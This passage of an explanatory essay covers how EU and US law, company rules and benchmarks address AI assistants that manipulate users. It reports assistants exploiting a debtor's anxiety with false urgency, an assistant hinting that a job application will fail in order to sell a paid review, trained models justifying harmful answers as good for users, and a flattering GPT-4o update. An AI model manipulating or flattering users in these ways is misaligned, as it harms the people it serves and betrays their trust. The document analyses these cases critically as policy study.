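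The assistant might not record that somebody is in debt. Targeting people by postcode can count as exploitation if the postcodes closely correlate with poverty, and the guidelines give the example of ads for predatory financial products in low-income areas. Targeting people by their phone model or travel habits generally doesn't count. But a model can learn to use any detail that predicts who will give in, as one did with users who liked red in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A combination of details that are harmless on their own could identify people in debt as reliably as a postcode does.

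### How much harm is significant

Losing €1,370 could easily be significant for a man who can't pay his rent. Authorities have to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They can also add up different kinds of harm, such as lost savings and the anxiety that follows.

The threshold leaves a large gap where the harm to each person is small, because the Commission says the effects must be significant for the individuals concerned in each case. An assistant that persuaded a million people to overpay by €10 each would cost them €10 million in total, but it might not break Article 5. Ordinary EU consumer law has no such threshold and could still apply.

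The harm test also allows a bank's assistant to infer the man's debt stress, as the lender's assistant did, and use it to help him, for example by suggesting free debt advice. The Commission explicitly allows banking services to use a customer's economic situation for the customer's benefit, if the services comply with the relevant laws. It also accepts that persuasion is lawful when people know the system's objective and get accurate information. So the ban covers a particular use of a user model, but a company may still hold the model if data-protection law allows.

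### Who is responsible

Article 5 applies both to the company that supplies an AI system and to the business that uses it. Where feasible and proportionate, suppliers must take effective measures against misuse they can reasonably foresee. For a chatbot, this can mean technical safeguards, restrictions on use and clear instructions to operators.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1-sol almost always declined to push an operator's goal against its own recommendation. Since at least one company can build a model that resists, a developer would have trouble arguing that nothing could be done about the loan pitch. They also found that outsiders struggle to recognise a hidden sales goal from the conversation alone. An authority would therefore need the lender's instructions to the assistant, and preferably records of how the assistant treated customers who were not in debt.

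### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and often power other companies' products. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Commission's list of these risks includes "harmful manipulation", along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the Associated Press article *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

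The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It specifically mentions personalised targeting and multi-turn conversations. Developers that sign the code agree to evaluate their models for this risk, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and add safeguards to any model that exceeds it.

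The indebted man is one person and not a high-stakes decision-maker, so the code would be relevant to his case only if the same model could exploit people like him on a large scale. The code is better suited to a model that could run thousands of tailored political conversations. Article 5 might be hard to apply there because the harm to each voter is so small.

### Data-protection law and profiling

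The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to profiling, even before any attempt at persuasion. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, preferences or behaviour. An assistant that infers from a user's late-night messages that he is stressed about debt is profiling him, even if he never mentioned debt.

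The lender therefore needs a legal basis for this profiling and must be open about it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the GDPR's fairness principle also forbids processing that is misleading, unexpected or unjustifiably detrimental to the person. The man can ask for his data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have it deleted. He also has an absolute right to stop profiling for direct marketing, but he can use that right only if he knows about the profiling.

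Stricter rules apply to sensitive categories of data such as health, religion and political opinions. If an AI assistant inferred that a borrower had an anxiety disorder, a lender would normally need the borrower's explicit consent to use that inference. Debt is not one of these categories, although it may be the most useful thing for a predatory lender to know.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Automatically rejecting a loan application would usually qualify. It is less clear whether the article covers automatically choosing the words most likely to make someone apply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a "significant effect" is easier to establish than the "significant harm" required by the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Automated profiling for political ads, for example, might have a significant effect without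 causing significant harm. Data-protection law may therefore prove more useful against manipulation than the AI Act's ban.

### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's first review of the list of banned practices, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), states that most of the member states consulted saw no need for changes. Those states had little practical experience to judge by.

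Lawmakers nevertheless expanded the list in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The wording on manipulation and vulnerability stayed the same.

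Companies that break Article 5 risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3%, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the makers of these models and test the models itself.

National authorities handle most other AI systems (Sorainen, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum calls this arrangement "highly fragmented and decentralized". The man in the example could complain to his national authority, but it might have far fewer specialists than the AI Office. McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people in July.

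Enforcement has started elsewhere. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that incidents at AI laboratories had led to a first test of the rules. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) finished its first inspections for banned AI practices in September, including some in telemarketing, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). By early December there seemed to be no published decision against an assistant for manipulating its users, so most of what lawyers can say about Article 5 still comes from the guidelines.

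### The contrast with American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice. The lender's false deadline would be a fairly ordinary case of deception. If the pitch was truthful but exploited the man's fear, the commission would have to show that the pitch caused substantial injury, that he couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury, and that it wasn't outweighed by other benefits.

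Some states have gone further, but mostly for narrower harms. Texas, for example, bans making or using AI systems with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The Texas law depends on intent, whereas the EU's ban can apply to manipulation that nobody planned. This difference matters greatly for assistants because training them on users' approval can produce manipulation that nobody intended.

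### What the companies' own rules cover

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic address manipulation in two kinds of document. Some set capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards, and others describe how the model should behave.

| Document | What it forbids | What it measures | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | No particular behaviour, but a model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Which situations are high-stakes and how much harm is severe |
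| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025 | Nothing on persuasion | Nothing on persuasion | – |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users towards an agenda of the model's own, and political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups | No capability threshold | When an operator's sales pitch becomes manipulation |
| Anthropic's constitution | Exploiting psychological weaknesses, even on an operator's instructions | No capability threshold | When an appeal to emotion is accurate and relevant |

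Google DeepMind added its threshold for manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm on a large scale. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with more than 10,000 people show how the company might measure this ability. A threshold based on success could miss a model that often tries to manipulate people but rarely succeeds.

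OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behaviour. The revised framework covers only severe harm, meaning roughly thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as labels that show where content came from. It said it would deal with the rest through its Model Spec, restrictions on political uses, and investigations of misuse.

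This description fits the loan pitch, which is a consumer protection matter and won't cause a catastrophe. It is less convincing for large-scale political manipulation, and Google DeepMind evidently reached a different conclusion five months later. After the change, no persuasion test result can delay a release under the framework. But OpenAI also signed the EU code, which separately commits it to assessing harmful manipulation.

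Ten days after the revision, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped the update, because it measured how well a model could change people's minds, and a model can also do a lot of harm by agreeing with them.

The Model Spec deals with behaviour more directly, allowing general political persuasion but not messages that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. It also bars models from adopting goals such as OpenAI's revenue for their own sake. But a lender's sales goal isn't the model's own, and operators may legitimately use an assistant to sell things, so the model has to judge when a pitch goes too far. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models differed widely from one another on this.

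Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is more specific about operators. They can restrict what Claude does, but may not make it manipulate users against their interests through false urgency, threats or the exploitation of emotions. The loan pitch uses false urgency and exploits his anxiety. Claude may appeal to emotions only where this is accurate and relevant, for example by telling someone that a dangerous symptom is a good reason to worry.

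The constitution also includes a useful test for unclear cases. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would identify a secret sales goal, but it works less well when a model can justify its behaviour to itself. The models that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified harmful answers as good for the user, and a model that reasons this way might be comfortable disclosing what it was doing.

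Users can't tell from these rules whether a model follows them. Researchers can check by testing a model with matched customers, as Jiang and colleagues did, but the companies haven't promised any specific limit on how differently a model may treat those customers.

### Profiles that people can read and correct

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose that people should be able to inspect, correct, delete or limit any lasting information that shapes an assistant's behaviour. If a man who kept seeing loan offers could open his profile and read "anxious about debt, likely to accept credit", he would at least know why.

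This works best for stored text. A user can delete the soft tokens that PRISM-X learned for each person, but can't read them. Information a model learned from its training data is even harder to remove. Deleting "anxious about debt" also gives little protection if the assistant infers it again the next time the man writes about his rent.

Dashboards like TalkTuner could show people, during a conversation, what an assistant has inferred about them, but the dashboards' accuracy is in doubt. A wrong reading could reassure someone that the assistant has inferred nothing about their finances, or upset them by showing a guess the assistant never used.

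Few Habermolt users revised the opinions their AI agents had written, and many people may likewise not bother to inspect their profiles. Inspection could still help those who don't check their own if regulators, researchers or consumer groups examined volunteers' profiles and reported what they found.

### Limiting which traits may shape an answer

Zhou, Chen and He would let assistants adapt freely to preferences such as tone and length. Health, political or religious inferences, emotional states and signs of vulnerability would need stronger consent and tighter limits. They also argue that an assistant should treat protections like these as constraints, which no amount of reward can outweigh. The assistant would choose in two steps:

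1. remove every action that breaks a constraint that applies in this situation
2. choose the action with the highest expected reward from those that remain

In the opening example of the anxious job applicant, the assistant was rewarded for someone else's profit. Its highest expected reward, 0.52, came from hinting that the application might fail and offering a paid review. A constraint against exploiting fear removes this option. The assistant then praises the letter and polishes it again, for a reward of 0.10, because telling the applicant to send it earns nothing. The constraint therefore prevents the worst behaviour but doesn't reward the assistant for helping.

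Banning an assistant from using a trait altogether can also do harm. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes protected customers who were short of money, which it couldn't have done if a rule had made it ignore their finances. It would be better to limit what the assistant may use the information for, so that it can recommend something cheaper but not press the customer for a quick decision.

Limits on how a model uses personal information are hard to verify. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* suggests that a model can stop mentioning a fact about someone while the fact still influences its recommendation. Comparing the answers given to customers who differ only in that fact would show whether it still has an effect.

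### Telling people about the tailoring

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required certain AI systems to tell people that they are interacting with AI. Companies must also label deepfakes and mark AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations have signed a code on how to label and mark this content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under these rules, a worried user would learn that he was talking to a machine, but not that it had chosen its words because he was worried.

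A notice that says "this message was tailored to you" could close that gap, but similar warnings didn't remove the advantage of targeted ads in experiments by Carrella and colleagues and by Matz and colleagues. This is awkward for the Commission, which relies on transparency to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The Act's own preamble recognises that people can be aware of an influence and still be unable to resist it.

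Disclosing the operator's aim might help more than disclosing that an answer is tailored, since almost every answer from a modern assistant is tailored to some degree. A message such as "This lender has asked its assistant to recommend loans" would give the man a reason to get a second opinion. None of the warning studies tested such a message. Its accuracy would depend on the lender's honesty, unless operators had to register their goals with the platform, as Jiang and colleagues propose.

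### Testing effects on people with ImpactBench

Independent tests could show which assistants put their users' interests first. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) describes a public benchmark led by the MIT Media Lab. It has 809 measures of behaviour, which experts or earlier benchmarks classify as good or bad for people. An AI model judges simulated conversations against these measures, and a website publishes the results with a short "nutrition label" for each model.

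The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting people's learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour just 16.3% of the time. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding undesirable behaviour, compared with 15.9 on showing desirable behaviour. A customer choosing an assistant would therefore learn more from its score for avoiding undesirable behaviour.

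The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers' measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, was 0.667:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Given these two figures, chance agreement would be about 50%, so the judge was about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing models broadly, but it leaves many individual verdicts in doubt. The rankings also changed with the users' age and the weight given to each measure, so a company could choose a favourable ranking to advertise.

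The benchmark is not well suited to finding models that target only a few people. Its totals average six conversations for each model on each measure. If 2% of simulated users had a weakness that the model exploited, and the users were drawn at random, the chance that any of the six had it would be only 11%. A model that behaved well with everyone else could still score highly. Adding matched pairs of users, one vulnerable and one not, would address this better than adding more measures.

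ImpactBench also records how models behave towards simulated people, not how they affect real ones. A model that encourages dependence in a test might have little effect on most users, and one that passes might still harm somebody over several months.

### A model of you that works for you

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2025) proposes giving each person an AI model that emulates their personality, values and preferences, as a defence against manipulation. The model would keep learning about its user, ask questions when unsure, and do work on their behalf. It would also screen incoming messages for propaganda, fraud and other attacks.

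A guardian angel could detect that the loan offer was aimed at the man's fear because it would also have information about that fear. It could then rewrite the message without the pressure, check whether the deadline was real, or suggest waiting until morning. An ordinary filter could not detect that a harmless-looking remark about sleep would affect this man more than others.

Gwern thinks such a model would be trustworthy because it is "by definition, allied with its principal", the person it works for. But training may fail to produce a model that fits this definition. The company supplying the model could tune it to favour its own products, which the user would find very hard to notice. The company would be less tempted to do this if the model ran on the user's own computer and was paid for by subscription, but the user would still depend on whoever trained the underlying model.

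A deeper problem with emulating the man is that an accurate copy would be as susceptible to the loan's appeal as he is. Gwern wants the model to produce what the user would, only better, so it would have to copy his values without his weaknesses, and someone has to decide which are which. The man may consider his generosity towards a brother who always needs money one of his best qualities, but his guardian angel may treat the brother's messages as attacks.

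The screening would also produce false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, and the guardian angel catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms would be correct, so a user might soon ignore its warnings. If it blocked the flagged messages instead, it would hide about 50 honest ones and gain considerable control over what the user knows.

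The model would also be valuable to thieves. A fraudster who stole it could test appeals on it until one worked, and it would be much more detailed than any simulated person built so far. Gwern rates the proposal's chance of being broadly right only as "possible", and accepts that guardian angels can't solve the larger problems of AI alignment. They might still be worth building for limited jobs such as checking loan offers, where a mistake does less harm and the model needs to know much less about its user.
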